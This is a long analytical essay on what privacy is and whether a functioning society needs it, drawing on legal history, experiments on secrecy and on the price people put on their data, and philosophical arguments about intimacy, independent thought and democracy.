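# Why people want privacy, and whether a functioning society needs it

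## What privacy is and what it would mean for a society to need it

Privacy is the condition in which other people cannot see, or do not look at, some part of a person's life, thoughts or records. A closed door can provide it, and so can a stranger on a train who looks out of the window instead of at the screen beside him. Lawyers, philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists have written about privacy at length, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy*, a survey of the literature, finds no definition that everyone accepts. So two people who argue about whether society needs privacy may mean different things by "privacy", by "needs", or by both.

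### A condition, a norm and a right

The simplest definitions treat privacy as a condition. The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman defines it as "the condition in which others are deprived of access to you". Critics objected that a climber who has fallen into a crevasse is out of everyone's reach, yet few people would say he enjoys privacy. Alan Westin, whose 1967 definition of privacy became one of the most influential, described solitary confinement as too much privacy. These cases show that the condition can be unwelcome, which is a problem only for someone who wants "privacy" to name something good. A definition used to ask whether a society needs privacy should not assume that it does.

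Westin defined privacy as a person's claim to decide what others learn about them, and many later writers made control the central idea. But a person can exercise full control and have little privacy left, as when a man posts his whole diary online. Susser (2016), in *Information Privacy and Social Self-Authorship*, treats control as only one strategy for the more basic task of drawing boundaries between what others should and should not know about us.

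That "should" refers to norms, which are shared rules of conduct that people enforce through approval, blame, gossip or exclusion, as well as law. Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy on such norms. She argues that a flow of information is acceptable when it fits the rules of its setting, so a patient may share a diagnosis with a doctor, but the doctor may not pass it on to an advertiser. James Rule objected that people dispute the rules of most settings. Judith DeCew objected that a settled rule can still be a bad one, as in the traditional family.

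A right to privacy is a moral or legal claim that others must not end a person's privacy without good reason. People can have this right on paper without having privacy. Erdos (2021), in *Comparing Constitutional Privacy and Data Protection Rights within the EU*, quotes a legal scholar of the 1960s who thought the Soviet constitution listed fundamental rights largely for propaganda. A shepherd alone on a hill, by contrast, has privacy even if no law gives him a right to it.

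Some philosophers doubt that the right to privacy is distinct from other rights. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1975 that every supposed violation of privacy violates some other right, over property or over one's own person. Thomas Scanlon replied that people have a special interest in being free from certain intrusions, and that the exact limits on watching matter less than whether people generally understand and observe some limits. Even if Thomson is correct about the right, privacy still exists as a condition, and one can still ask what happens to a society that has less of it.

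### Secrecy, anonymity and the freedom to decide

Privacy overlaps with secrecy, but they are not the same. A hospital patient's records are private, yet many people in the health system read them, so they aren't secret. A government's war plans are secret but not part of anyone's private life. Concealment is narrower, and means keeping a fact from people who would treat you differently if they knew it. Someone who draws the bathroom curtains conceals nothing in this sense, because the neighbours already know what people do in bathrooms.

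Anonymity hides who did something but not what they did. It can be weak protection, as the facts of the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) show. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant that required Google to hand over phone locations in three steps. Google first supplied, without names, the locations of phones it had recorded within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Officers narrowed the list and received two hours of location data for the remaining phones, still without names but including movements outside the 150-metre radius. They narrowed it again, and Google identified three people. Everyone on the first list was anonymous, but they had already lost some privacy about where they had been, and their anonymity depended on officers not selecting them.

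Writers also use the word "privacy" for several different interests. The philosopher Beate Roessler distinguishes informational privacy, which concerns what others know about a person, from local privacy, the seclusion of a home, and decisional privacy, the freedom to make one's own choices without interference. American constitutional law relies heavily on decisional privacy. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned convictions for giving married people contraceptive advice. It extended the same right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and reversed that extension in 2022. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Europe these matters count as questions of personal freedom. That usage is clearer, because a state that bans contraception takes away a choice even if it never learns who uses it. Enforcing the ban does involve informational privacy, since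 officials have to find out who uses contraception before they can punish them.

### Who is watching, and whether anyone can watch back

A person has privacy from somebody in particular. Slate's *The Fifty Shades of Grey Paradox* (2015) illustrates this with an erotic bestseller that owed much of its success to e-readers. A woman could read it on the London Underground without other passengers knowing, but Amazon knew the title, the page she had reached, how long she had spent on each page and which passages she had highlighted. She had gained social privacy, which is privacy from friends, relatives, colleagues and strangers, but given up institutional privacy, which is privacy from companies, governments and other organisations. A paper copy does the reverse, because other passengers can see the cover but nobody records her reading.

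People seem to worry more about privacy from people they know than about privacy from institutions. *Aliases, creeping, and wall cleaning* (Raynes-Goldie, 2010), a year-long study of Facebook users in their twenties in Toronto, found that they cared about controlling their personal information but worried mostly about social privacy. The study covered only one city and one website in its early years, but the finding is plausible because people feel a relative's disapproval and usually don't notice a database. A database is harder to ignore when its owner might share the contents. The Express Tribune reports that Samirah, a US state lawmaker, found a record of his listening to the Quran in his Amazon file and immediately thought of how police and intelligence agencies had watched Muslims after the attacks of September 2001.

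Information also passes between acquaintances and institutions. Gürses and Diaz's *Two tales of privacy in online social networks* criticizes other computer scientists for treating social privacy, institutional privacy and state surveillance as unrelated problems. When friends label one another in photographs, they make it easier for facial recognition to identify protesters in a crowd. A social network that overrides its users' settings exposes their information to people they know.

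Another difference is whether the watched can watch back. Observation is mutual among passengers in a railway carriage, who can all see one another. Amazon's observation of its readers is one-way, because they see only the text. The journalist Kari Paul had to make a request under a California privacy law to learn what the company held on her. RetailWire's *Amazon knows a lot about its customers' reading habits* (2020) reprints an extract in which she discovers that on one February afternoon she read a novel for 20 minutes and 30 seconds, starting at 4.37. Institutions do much of the one-way watching, but individuals can do it too, as when a jealous former partner follows someone through a false account. Institutions can also come closer to mutual observation, as a state would if it published its officials' records along with everyone else's.

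### From an article about gossip to a constitutional right

The legal history of privacy usually starts with *The Right to Privacy* (1890), by the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis. They were alarmed by "instantaneous photographs" and newspaper gossip, and they wanted to show that the common law already contained a remedy. They looked at cases in which judges had stopped the publication of private papers, and asked what those judges had really been protecting. If a husband notes in his diary that he and his wife ate dinner apart one evening, nobody may publish the entry, or even the fact taken from it. Property cannot explain this protection, because the sentence has no literary value worth owning. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the law was protecting an "inviolate personality", and they called the wider principle the right "to be let alone", a phrase they took from Judge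 Cooley.

Courts and constitutions took the idea up slowly. Brandeis, by then a Supreme Court justice, applied it to wiretapping in a 1928 dissent (*Louis Brandeis Co-Authors Pioneering Article*, Today in Civil Liberties History), and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights included privacy in 1948. Erdos found that only five of the 27 present EU states recognised a general right to privacy in their constitutions before 1990, while almost three quarters do now. Constitutional protection for the home and for correspondence is much older, first recognised on average in 1895 and 1911 respectively. What counts as private is still changing. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in Chatrie's case, by six votes to three, that people can reasonably expect privacy in their phones' location records even when a company stores them, according to Macdonald's *The Supreme Court just limited police access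 to your phone's location trail* (2026).

### Wanting privacy and benefiting from other people's

Nothing so far settles who benefits from privacy. An employee who is looking for another job, for example, might take interview calls in her car and tell nobody at work. If her manager knew, she might lose a promotion, or lose her job before she had found the next one. This is concealment in the strict sense, and it disadvantages the manager, who keeps planning projects around someone who is about to leave. Her colleagues may also have to cover for her at short notice.

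When a worker hides her job search from her employer, other people gain too. The firm that hires her gets a worker who might never have dared to apply openly. Colleagues who have no plans to move may also gain, since an employer who cannot tell who is looking has a reason to treat everyone well enough to stay. Whether the gains exceed the losses depends on facts about labour markets, which her motives cannot settle. She wants privacy for her own sake, but its social value, meaning the benefit it brings to other people, could be large, nil or negative.

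Society can also need privacy that an individual doesn't want. A voter who would happily sell his vote has no wish for a secret ballot, but everyone else benefits from his having to use one. Warren and Brandeis argued that privacy mattered to both the individual and society, because exposure caused mental pain and printed gossip coarsened its readers. The legal scholar Richard Posner later argued the opposite, that people often hide facts about themselves to mislead others. Privacy sometimes harms people inside the home. Third Bit's *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026) describes how reformers and feminists often had to win laws on child protection and domestic violence over the objections of male heads of household, who invoked privacy to keep the state out. The household privacy those men defended did little for the other people living there.

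### Four readings of "society needs privacy"

Someone who says that society needs privacy may mean that society cannot exist without it, or only that privacy helps. The statement could be making at least four different claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the others.

The boldest claim is that no society exists without privacy. A single lasting society without it would refute this, so the evidence has to come from ethnography and history. If privacy of thought counts, the claim is true but uninteresting, because nobody can read minds and so every society so far has had some. To be worth testing, the claim has to concern something people could in practice do away with, such as unobserved time or rules against looking. Differences between cultures do not refute it by themselves, because each culture might protect something different. Finding privacy everywhere would not prove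 that societies need it, since every known society also has quarrels and it does not follow that societies need those. A supporter would also have to show how a society fails when it loses privacy.

A second claim is that cooperation fails without privacy. Researchers can test this by raising observability, the chance that others learn what a person did, while holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether people stop contributing to common projects or keeping their promises. If cooperation held steady or rose under full observation, that would count heavily against the claim. A collapse would support it, but a modest decline would not be enough to show that cooperation fails. The kind of cooperation also matters. People may keep paying into a common fund when they are watched, even if business partners would stop giving each other frank advice. Scholars who consider privacy necessary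 for cooperation tend to have in mind trust within particular associations.

Many writers who defend privacy as a public good need only the milder claim that society works worse without it. *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* (2018), a post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, argues that privacy "allows society to progress", because people under surveillance censor themselves and conform. Lawyers call this a chilling effect: people give up lawful speech, reading or association because someone may be watching. The claim that society works worse without privacy is comparative, so no single society can refute it. A measured loss that followed an increase in surveillance, and that nothing else explained, would support it. Equal or larger gains from the same surveillance, such as fraud uncovered or violence prevented, would count against it.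 The balance may well differ between bedrooms and public accounts, and may well depend on whether the watchers use what they learn.

The remaining possibility is that only a certain kind of society needs privacy, with liberal democracy as the usual candidate. Spiros Simitis called the right to privacy "a constitutive element of a democratic society". Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 1983, when it held that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to make their own plans. But if a country counts as a liberal democracy only when it respects privacy, the claim is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. To test the claim, one has to identify democracies by other features, such as governments losing elections and critics staying out of prison, and then see whether those features persist when people have less privacy.

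Most of the EU states that were democracies before 1990 had no general right to privacy in their constitutions, but this is weak evidence against the claim that a functioning society needs privacy. Many of those constitutions protected homes and letters, and we can infer little from a missing clause about how much officials could see. A better counterexample would be a country whose officials could follow nearly everyone's reading, meetings and messages for decades while its opposition went on organising and winning elections. The claim would be supported if an opposition weakened once officials could see its members and recovered when they no longer could. A village where everyone knows everyone's business, but the police do not open the mail, is little evidence either way.

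## Surveys and pricing experiments on what people keep private

Alan Westin listed four things privacy does for the person who has it. Personal autonomy lets people try out an opinion or a plan before others can pressure them about it. Emotional release lets them drop their public manner, complain about the boss or cry. Self-evaluation means making sense of what has happened and deciding what to do about it. Limited and protected communication lets people confide in a spouse, a doctor or a lawyer without telling everyone else. None of the four is about hiding wrongdoing, although all of them would also help someone planning a fraud.

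*More Than Defense in Daily Experience of Privacy*, by Lombardi and Ciceri, examines which functions of privacy people notice in their own lives. The study asked 180 people aged 18 to 50 to describe experiences of privacy in their own words, then asked closed questions about an everyday example. Participants gave weight to "defense from social threats", a reason to seek privacy. They also reported two benefits of having it, which the paper calls system maintenance and system development. These roughly mean keeping oneself going and growing as a person. Emotional release seems to belong with maintenance, and self-evaluation with development.

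Participants recognised privacy's defensive function more easily online and seemed to get its positive benefits mainly in physical places. A likely reason is that people can rest in a bedroom without thinking about privacy, while online they think about it mostly when a website requests or leaks their information.

The sample is small, and people describe only what they remember and are willing to tell. "Defense from social threats" also covers very different cases. A man who hides an illness from a gossiping neighbour and a man who hides an affair from his wife could both honestly choose that answer, but the second man probably wouldn't mention the affair if a researcher asked for an example.

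### What people keep secret

Anonymous questionnaires about specific secrets overcome some of this reticence. *The Experience of Secrecy* (Slepian, Chun and Mason, 2017) defines a secret as an intention to conceal information from one or more people.

The researchers asked 1,000 people to describe a secret they were keeping, and an assistant sorted the answers into 38 categories. A second coder agreed with the sorting 84 percent of the time, and agreement was almost as high on the secrets of another 1,000 people. Three online samples of 200 people then said, for each category, whether they had ever had the experience and, if so, whether they had never hidden it, used to hide it, hid it from some people or hid it from everyone. At least 96 percent of each sample had a current secret. The average participant had 13, including about five kept from everyone. Two hundred picnickers in New York's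 Central Park averaged about as many secrets but kept only three from everyone.

The category names allow the secrets to be sorted roughly by whether they harm anyone, though Slepian and colleagues did not do this themselves. About nine of the 38 categories would give someone a fair complaint: harming a person, theft, other illegal acts, lies, violated trust, emotional infidelity, sexual infidelity, an affair with someone else's partner, and cheating at work or school. Four are harmless or pleasant: surprises, marriage proposals, hobbies and ambitions. The other 25 or so are mostly painful, embarrassing or nobody else's business, such as trauma, mental illness, money, sexual orientation and unhappiness with one's body.

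Harmful secrets rank higher when the list is ordered by how many people keep each one from everybody. The top seven in the online samples were thoughts about someone other than one's partner, sexual behaviour, a lie, romantic desire, violated trust, theft and emotional infidelity. Four of these count as harmful. But the two most common usually harm nobody, since "sexual behaviour" in Scientific American's summary of the research means things like pornography and fantasies. Much of the theft was petty, such as keeping too much change from a shop. In a later sample of 50,000 people that Slepian (2024) describes, sexual behaviour came first and secret ambitions ranked above violated trust and theft.

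The research doesn't give a percentage of secrets that harm others, and we can't work one out from the category names, because a single category can include both harmful and harmless secrets. A person may lie to spare a friend's feelings or to cover up a fraud. A secret about "finances" could be a gambling debt hidden from a spouse, or savings hidden from a spouse who gambles.

When Slepian and Koch (2021) had people compare common secrets with one another, they arranged them by how immoral they were, how far they involved relationships and how far they served a goal. Secrets that people saw as immoral caused the most shame. According to Slepian's review, a confidant who finds a secret morally objectionable is also more likely to pass it on as a punishment. Someone with such a secret therefore has a practical reason to tell nobody, apart from shame.

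Keeping a secret can itself be a burden. In one of the 2017 samples, participants actively hid a given secret about 1.8 times a month, and caught themselves thinking about it outside those moments about 4.2 times. The more often their minds wandered to a secret, the more they felt it had hurt their well-being, while the number of times they hid it predicted no additional harm. These are correlations, and an awful secret would cause both the brooding and the unhappiness. Even so, the findings fit poorly with Westin's picture of privacy as rest. People who keep secrets anyway presumably expect disclosure to be worse.

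### What people will pay or accept

Economists prefer to watch what people give up for privacy. For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein sent research assistants to the entrances of two women's clothing stores in a Pittsburgh-area mall, where shoppers received a gift card for filling in a short survey. Shoppers in the four main groups could end up with either a $10 card, whose purchases the researchers would not link to the shopper's name, or a $12 card, whose purchases they would. Some shoppers received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 card, in effect selling their purchase data for $2. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 card, in effect paying $2 for anonymity.

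Both groups of shoppers were choosing between an anonymous card and a card with $2 more on it but less privacy, so in standard economic theory the card they started with should make no difference. But 52.1 percent of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only 9.7 percent of those who started with the $12 card gave up $2 to get anonymity. Shoppers who started with neither card fell in between, with 42.2 percent choosing the anonymous card when the description sheet listed it first and 26.7 percent when it came second, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Inattention doesn't explain the results, because 95.7 percent of a control group took the anonymous card when it was also the one with more money on it.

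The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Shoppers who already have anonymity are reluctant to trade it for money, while those who already have $12 are reluctant to give up money for anonymity. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that this could reinforce itself, since people who think they have little privacy will accept less money for it and then have even less privacy. A single choice of gift card cannot show whether that happens over years, but it does make it doubtful that privacy has one true value, since it is unclear which group's choices would reveal it.

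Other prices people put on their data shift about as easily. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked people to value their Facebook data. Valuations were 14 to 22 percent lower when sharing was the default than when people had to opt in, and 37 to 53 percent lower when the prices offered ran from $0 to $50 rather than from $50 to $100.

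What people say about privacy is a poor guide to what they keep private. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, ran an experiment during the launch of digital wallets for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students who said they cared about privacy gave up private data for convenience, for small incentives, or after reading reassuring but irrelevant information. The random order in which the wallets appeared affected which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences. Telling them more about the trade-offs did not help. In *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with cookie banners, users accepted all tracking more than half the time even when the design did not encourage it, and many dismissed the banner without choosing.

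Researchers call the gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their behavior the privacy paradox. The Pittsburgh shoppers who turned down $2 make it hard to accept that this concern is generally insincere. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) attributes the gap to uncertainty about risk, based on another online experiment. People who can't tell how a disclosure will harm them have nothing definite to weigh against an immediate reward. The students' indifference to extra information fits this explanation poorly, unless the information left the risk as vague as before.

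### Separating the taste from the consequences

None of these experiments can distinguish a shopper who dislikes being tracked from one who wants to hide a purchase she is planning. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1980 that people might object to losing privacy both because they value it as a good and because "privacy raises the probability that their crimes would succeed". Lin (2021), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, designed an experiment to measure the two kinds of preference separately. An intrinsic preference is a taste for keeping a fact private regardless of what follows, while an instrumental preference is the wish to avoid the consequences of others knowing it.

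In Lin's model, a person shares a fact with a firm if P − c − ΔT > 0. P is the payment for sharing, and c is the person's taste for privacy, measured in money. ΔT is what he gets by staying silent minus what he gets if the firm knows the fact. If he benefits from the firm knowing, ΔT is negative, which gives him a reason to share.

Members of an online panel first completed what looked like an ordinary market research survey from the University of Chicago. It asked about smartwatches, plans to buy digital devices, and personal details such as income, age and children, with a "prefer not to say" option for the personal questions. After they had finished, and could no longer change their answers, a new screen asked them to tick a box for each item they agreed to share with a smartwatch manufacturer. Lin therefore knew most of the facts that people withheld from the company, which researchers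 normally can't see.

Lin then randomly varied the consequences of sharing. In one group, each item a participant shared added one percentage point to the chance of winning a gift card. Income and buying plans didn't affect the reward, so a refusal to share had to come from a taste for privacy. In the other group, the company wanted well-off customers who planned to buy a device, so participants whose data fit that description got a better chance of winning and the others got a worse one. The difference between the groups measures the instrumental motive. Lin also varied the value of the card, including zero, to measure the choices in dollars.

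Many people refused to share personal information even when nothing depended on what they revealed. Without payment, half shared their gender, 36 percent their income and 29 percent the number of their children. With an average payment of 33 cents an item, these shares rose to 70, 56 and 53 percent. Lin estimated the average taste for privacy at $0.14 for gender, $2.37 for information about children and about $10 for a full profile. The estimates varied so much from person to person that a firm would have to pay almost $30 each to get full profiles from 97.5 percent of people.

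Once sharing had consequences, participants who planned to buy became more willing to share their plans, and those who didn't became less willing. The shared data therefore made the group look keener to buy than it was, though this skew was only marginally significant. There was no clear skew for income. Lin attributes this to richer people having more to gain from disclosure but also a stronger taste for privacy. The evidence for that stronger taste is mixed. The 2021 draft reports raw correlations in which wealthier people value privacy more, but then describes the people with the strongest estimated taste for privacy as less wealthy.

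If people hid facts only to avoid the consequences of revealing them, a firm could infer those facts from a refusal to share data. Lin tested how much a firm could infer by simulating one that sets a price for each customer from the shared data. Telling the firm who had refused raised its average price from $179 to $194, close to the ideal $199. But its loss relative to having everyone's data fell only slightly, from $2,441 to $2,384 per thousand customers, because the refusers differed too much from one another for the firm to infer much about any one of them.

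This is good evidence against the view that people want privacy only to conceal something, but weaker evidence about how common concealment is. The unflattering facts were a modest income and no wish for a new gadget, and revealing them only slightly lowered a participant's chance in a lottery. Testing the claim that concealment is mostly deception would require higher stakes, such as an affair or a theft to hide. The smartwatch company was also fictitious and so unfamiliar to participants, while the young Facebook users in Toronto worried mostly about people they knew.

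In *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, Elliott and Soifer (2022) argue that people who say they are worried about privacy and AI usually fear that someone will use information to harm them, for example by denying them a loan or stealing their identity. Elliott and Soifer distinguish this fear from an interest in privacy itself. Even a "perfect voyeur", who watches another person but never acts on what he sees, violates that interest. Their paper is a philosophical argument, not a survey, so "usually" is their judgement.

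Their account of privacy also blurs Lin's distinction. In their view, people want privacy because they care how others see them, so they show different sides of themselves to different people. A man who hides his temper from a new girlfriend is both shaping how she sees him and trying to keep her from leaving. People may also care about who profits from their data, apart from who sees it. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* separates letting others see one's data from letting them trade it as an asset, and supports models in which people care about both.

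### What the seller's price leaves out

Even a stable price would measure only what privacy is worth to the person who sells it. In the experiment by Athey and colleagues, small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Any resulting harm fell on the friends, not on the students who took the reward.

Selling data can also affect other people in less obvious ways. In another of Lin's simulations, customers' only reason to withhold data was a taste for privacy, and the firm lost $1,440 per thousand customers because some of them did so. About 61 percent of the loss came from a poorer model of how customers in general respond to prices, and the rest from knowing less about particular people. A customer who sells her data therefore helps the firm set prices for customers who refused. Some of them will pay more and some less, but she has no reason to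 consider these effects when she decides how much to ask for her data.

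## Arguments that intimacy, independent thought and democracy need privacy

Philosophers who defend privacy usually start from something most people want to keep, such as friendship, originality or free elections, rather than from what people would pay for privacy. They argue that it could not survive if everyone could see everything. If so, privacy is a precondition for it. A single convincing case of friendship without privacy would refute that claim about friendship, though privacy might still help friendships in general.

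### Friendship and what friends tell each other

The legal philosopher Charles Fried defined intimacy as telling someone about actions, thoughts or feelings that one does not share with everybody. He thought privacy gives people the "moral capital" they spend in friendship and love. James Rachels made a broader case in 1975. He began with easy examples, such as the chess champion Bobby Fischer, who would have been at a disadvantage if his opponent could learn his analysis of an unfinished game. Rachels then argued that even ordinary people with nothing special to hide need privacy, because they want different kinds of relationships with colleagues, doctors, friends and spouses, and must control who knows what to keep those relationships distinct.

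Fried and Rachels both assume that relationships differ in what people share in them. They add that if everyone knew everything about everyone, nobody could share more with a friend than with an acquaintance, so the differences between the two would disappear.

People do share selectively. In the surveys of secrecy, the average participant had told somebody about most of their secrets. They had told nobody the rest, so those secrets did not distinguish their friends from strangers.

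The claim that sharing private information makes a relationship intimate is more doubtful. Reiman (1995), in *Driving to the Panopticon*, points out that people tell private things to priests, therapists and strangers on aeroplanes without becoming close to them, and that two people can be intensely close before they know much about each other. He thinks intimacy depends on how much people care about each other. He had earlier called the view that friends must tell each other what they withhold from everyone else "both compelling and hauntingly distasteful". Presumably he found it distasteful that, on this view, a friend's confidences are valuable because other people don't hear them.

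According to Farber's review of her 1992 book, Julie Inness grounds intimacy in the human capacity for "love, liking, and care" and treats privacy as control over the intimate parts of life. By that definition, people who lose control over intimate matters lose privacy, but it remains an open question whether they would also stop loving each other.

Lippert-Rasmussen (2017), in *Brain Privacy, Intimacy, and Authenticity*, disputes the other assumption, that people could not treat friends differently if everyone knew everything about everyone. He imagines brain scanners that make everyone's thoughts visible to everyone else. A man's friend and his taxi driver would both know his sexual fantasies, but he could choose to discuss them only with the friend. Lippert-Rasmussen counts a fact as common knowledge between two people only if each knows that the other knows it and they have signalled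 that they may mention it and reason from it. Friends could show their closeness by what they acknowledge, and social norms could stop the driver from raising the subject.

Neighbours in apartment blocks with thin walls already do something like this when they hear one another's quarrels and say nothing about them in the lift. If the arrangement can work for everything, intimacy is possible even when other people know what was said or done, as long as they show restraint. The man in the taxi has no other protection if the driver starts talking.

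Katharina Hadjimatheou objected that such norms could not support intimacy between parents and children. An exhausted parent may briefly have thoughts that would hurt a child who could read them, and a rule about polite topics of conversation would do little to comfort the child. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks this is a strong objection. He suggests either limiting his claim to adults or accepting that the relationship would change but denying that it would end. In support of the second option, he says that people romanticise children if they think them too fragile for the truth. Limiting the claim to adults concedes a lot, because most people first learn what closeness is from a parent.

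If Fried and Rachels were right that close relationships require privacy, and if no society could last without such relationships, then no society could last without privacy. After the objections, a weaker claim remains, that privacy makes it easier to become close to people gradually and to keep relationships separate. This supports the claim that society works worse without privacy.

### When the household's privacy protects an abuser

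A couple's privacy from outsiders can leave one of them with nobody to turn to. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that when the state stays out of the home, it leaves the more powerful person there in charge, usually the man. In her view, a right to privacy then hides the injuries he inflicts and gives the state a reason not to intervene. She saw appeals to this right as another way of pushing women into a part of life that politics does not reach. Reiman, who defends privacy, concedes that it has often concealed the abuse of women and children.

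The philosopher Anita Allen accepted that privacy can shield abuse but denied that this is a reason to abolish it. People do not reject liberty because some use it to harm others. If nothing at home were private, the state could inspect everything that happened there. Governments have also used their power over families against women, for example in compulsory sterilisation programmes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen and others see the task as drawing a new boundary, so that the state takes domestic abuse seriously without imposing itself on the most intimate parts of women's lives.

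MacKinnon's objection exposes an ambiguity in the argument from intimacy without refuting it. A husband who reads his wife's messages has ended her privacy from him, while both of them still have privacy from the police. If people need to confide selectively, she needs to be able to write to her sister without his seeing it. A rule that keeps the police out of the house doesn't help her do that, and may help him. The household's privacy from the state and each member's privacy from the rest of the household can therefore have opposite effects, so defending one does not necessarily defend the other.

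### Room to form and revise a view

Reiman wrote about planned road systems that would record where every car went. Each journey is public, but a complete record could show who a driver's friends are and whether she is faithful to her husband. He compared these systems to the Panopticon, a prison Jeremy Bentham designed with cells in a ring around a guard post. The prisoners know the guard can see them at any moment, so they control themselves even when nobody is in the post. Reiman especially worried that combined records would make people's whole lives visible from a single point.

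His most ambitious argument has four steps:

1. People who know that others can observe them expect to be judged, so they act in ways that most people accept.
2. Thoughts and feelings follow behaviour.
3. People who are always observable therefore come to think and feel conventionally, and lose practice in making sense of their own lives.
4. Criticism, creativity and rebellion depend on that practice.

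He concludes that a society where everyone is always visible would not need to oppress dissidents, because nobody would be tempted to dissent.

Reiman calls this the most speculative of the risks he describes, and he offers little support for it. He bases the step from behaviour to thought on a saying attributed to Pascal, that someone who kneels and moves his lips in prayer will come to believe. He illustrates the result with the film *Demolition Man*, whose closely monitored citizens talk like children. Studies of chilling effects can test whether people behave more cautiously when watched, but people can behave cautiously without changing their minds. Many people under dictatorships have said the required things for decades without believing them. Reiman could answer that they could usually say something else in a kitchen or to a trusted friend, while his imagined citizens have no such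 privacy.

A more modest argument is that without privacy, people may avoid doing something lawful but unpopular for fear of losing a job or a promotion. Reiman borrows John Stuart Mill's point that ostracism works like force, because it changes what people do without giving them any reason to change their minds. One objection is that people of strong character would speak up anyway. Reiman replies that rules have to suit the people who actually exist, and that "if people were heroes we wouldn't need privacy at all". It would also be unjust to punish harmless eccentrics, even if they were brave enough to bear it. Even future heroes need somewhere to practise forming judgements before they can withstand ridicule.

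This argument is partly persuasive, but privacy protects bad ideas as well as good ones. Someone who develops a conspiracy theory alone also escapes the ridicule and friendly correction that might have stopped him. William Simon complains that defenders of privacy prize individual control over information at the expense of sharing and sociability. Independent thought requires both time to work alone and time to show the work to others, and the argument does not establish how long either should be.

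Some of the evidence for working alone concerns interruption more than observation. Kasper, in *Privacy as a Social Good*, cites research in which people with complicated jobs were much more satisfied in private workspaces, and people in every type of job studied generally preferred privacy to being accessible. A quiet office would meet part of that need even if it had a hidden camera. Her example from the sociologist Erving Goffman fits Reiman's argument better. Adults talk aloud to themselves to rehearse conversations and get through difficult tasks, but they stop as soon as anyone catches them because they risk looking mad.

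One blogger, who used to think that privacy was valuable only for self-defence, spent several years telling almost anything to anyone who asked. At first this seemed to work, since secrets no longer piled up and ordinary embarrassments hurt less. Later the writer noticed that the feelings on display had become suspiciously presentable. The writer's explanation is that someone who has to report every feeling has a motive not to notice the awkward ones. That makes it harder to change one's mind, since a person can't act on a doubt without first noticing it. The writer suspects that organisations that announce their thinking as it happens similarly make it needlessly hard for themselves to reconsider.

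This is one person's recollection, and several years of adult life could have changed the writer in many other ways. But it describes a different route to shallow thinking from Reiman's, because the writer had volunteered and the effect doesn't require a hostile audience or any penalty.

Lippert-Rasmussen thinks a world of transparent minds would be easier to live in than either account suggests, because shame depends on comparison. A person who believes only he has disgraceful thoughts feels worse than one who can see that everybody has them. The surveys of secrecy give this some support, since nearly everyone in them was hiding something. Brain scanners would also remove the blogger's temptation to ignore a feeling, because nobody gains much by ignoring what everyone else can read.

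The novelist Milan Kundera described a case in which exposure was not mutual. In 1970 or 1971 the Czechoslovak police turned private conversations between the writer Jan Procházka and a professor he liked to drink with into a radio serial. Procházka had sworn, told dirty jokes and been rude about his friends, and at first the broadcasts discredited him. Listeners only gradually decided that the police had done something much worse. Lippert-Rasmussen responds to such cases by arguing that only the state can choose whose conversations to broadcast, and that one can object to this unequal power without objecting to the loss of privacy itself.

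Lippert-Rasmussen's answer works for faults that most people share. It helps much less for a gay man in a country that punishes homosexuality. Even if he knows that his neighbours have petty and spiteful thoughts, they can still report him, and mutual transparency makes him easier to find. So Lippert-Rasmussen weakens the argument that people need privacy to avoid shame, but leaves the argument that they need it to avoid punishment largely intact. He and Reiman could also both be right, because he describes a world in which everybody sees everybody, while Reiman describes one in which a single observer sees everyone.

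If Reiman's argument succeeds, a society without privacy could still exist, and its members might cooperate very smoothly, but none of them would be able to see what was wrong with it. The argument therefore supports the claims that society works worse without privacy and that liberal democracy in particular needs it.

### Thomson's reduction and Reiman's answer

Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that privacy is one thing, though everyone discussed so far has written as if it were. Reiman's 1976 essay *Privacy, intimacy, and personhood* starts from her remark about the right to privacy that "nobody seems to have any very clear idea what it is". In one of her examples, a man keeps a picture locked in a wall safe and someone uses a special device to look at it through the wall. Thomson thought this violated the owner's property rights, which include a right that others not look at what he owns.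 She thought that someone who eavesdrops on a quarrelling couple with an amplifier violates their right not to be listened to, which is one of their rights over their own persons. In her view, the right to privacy is just a cluster of such rights, so she saw no need to look for something they all have in common.

Thomas Scanlon replied to Thomson that no one has a general right not to be looked at, since a right that broad would be unworkable. If Scanlon is right, Thomson has explained privacy using rights that do not exist. The philosopher Raymond Geuss sided with Thomson and went further. He accepted that many of the things people call privacy are valuable, but thought the reasons for protecting them had little in common.

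Thomson's argument does little to weaken the case from intimacy or independent thought. If lovers need a closed door, they need it whether the law classes an intrusion as a breach of privacy or as trespass. Geuss's argument is a stronger challenge. Friends may need tact from people who know their affairs, and an opposition party may need confidential meetings. If these two needs have nothing important in common, then even successful arguments for each would not add up to one case for "privacy", and a society could reasonably protect the meetings and neglect the tact. Legal scholars still disagree about this. Solove (2026) defends a flexible taxonomy of privacy against the search for a single essence, and believes that the choice between them often affects whether people get enough protection.

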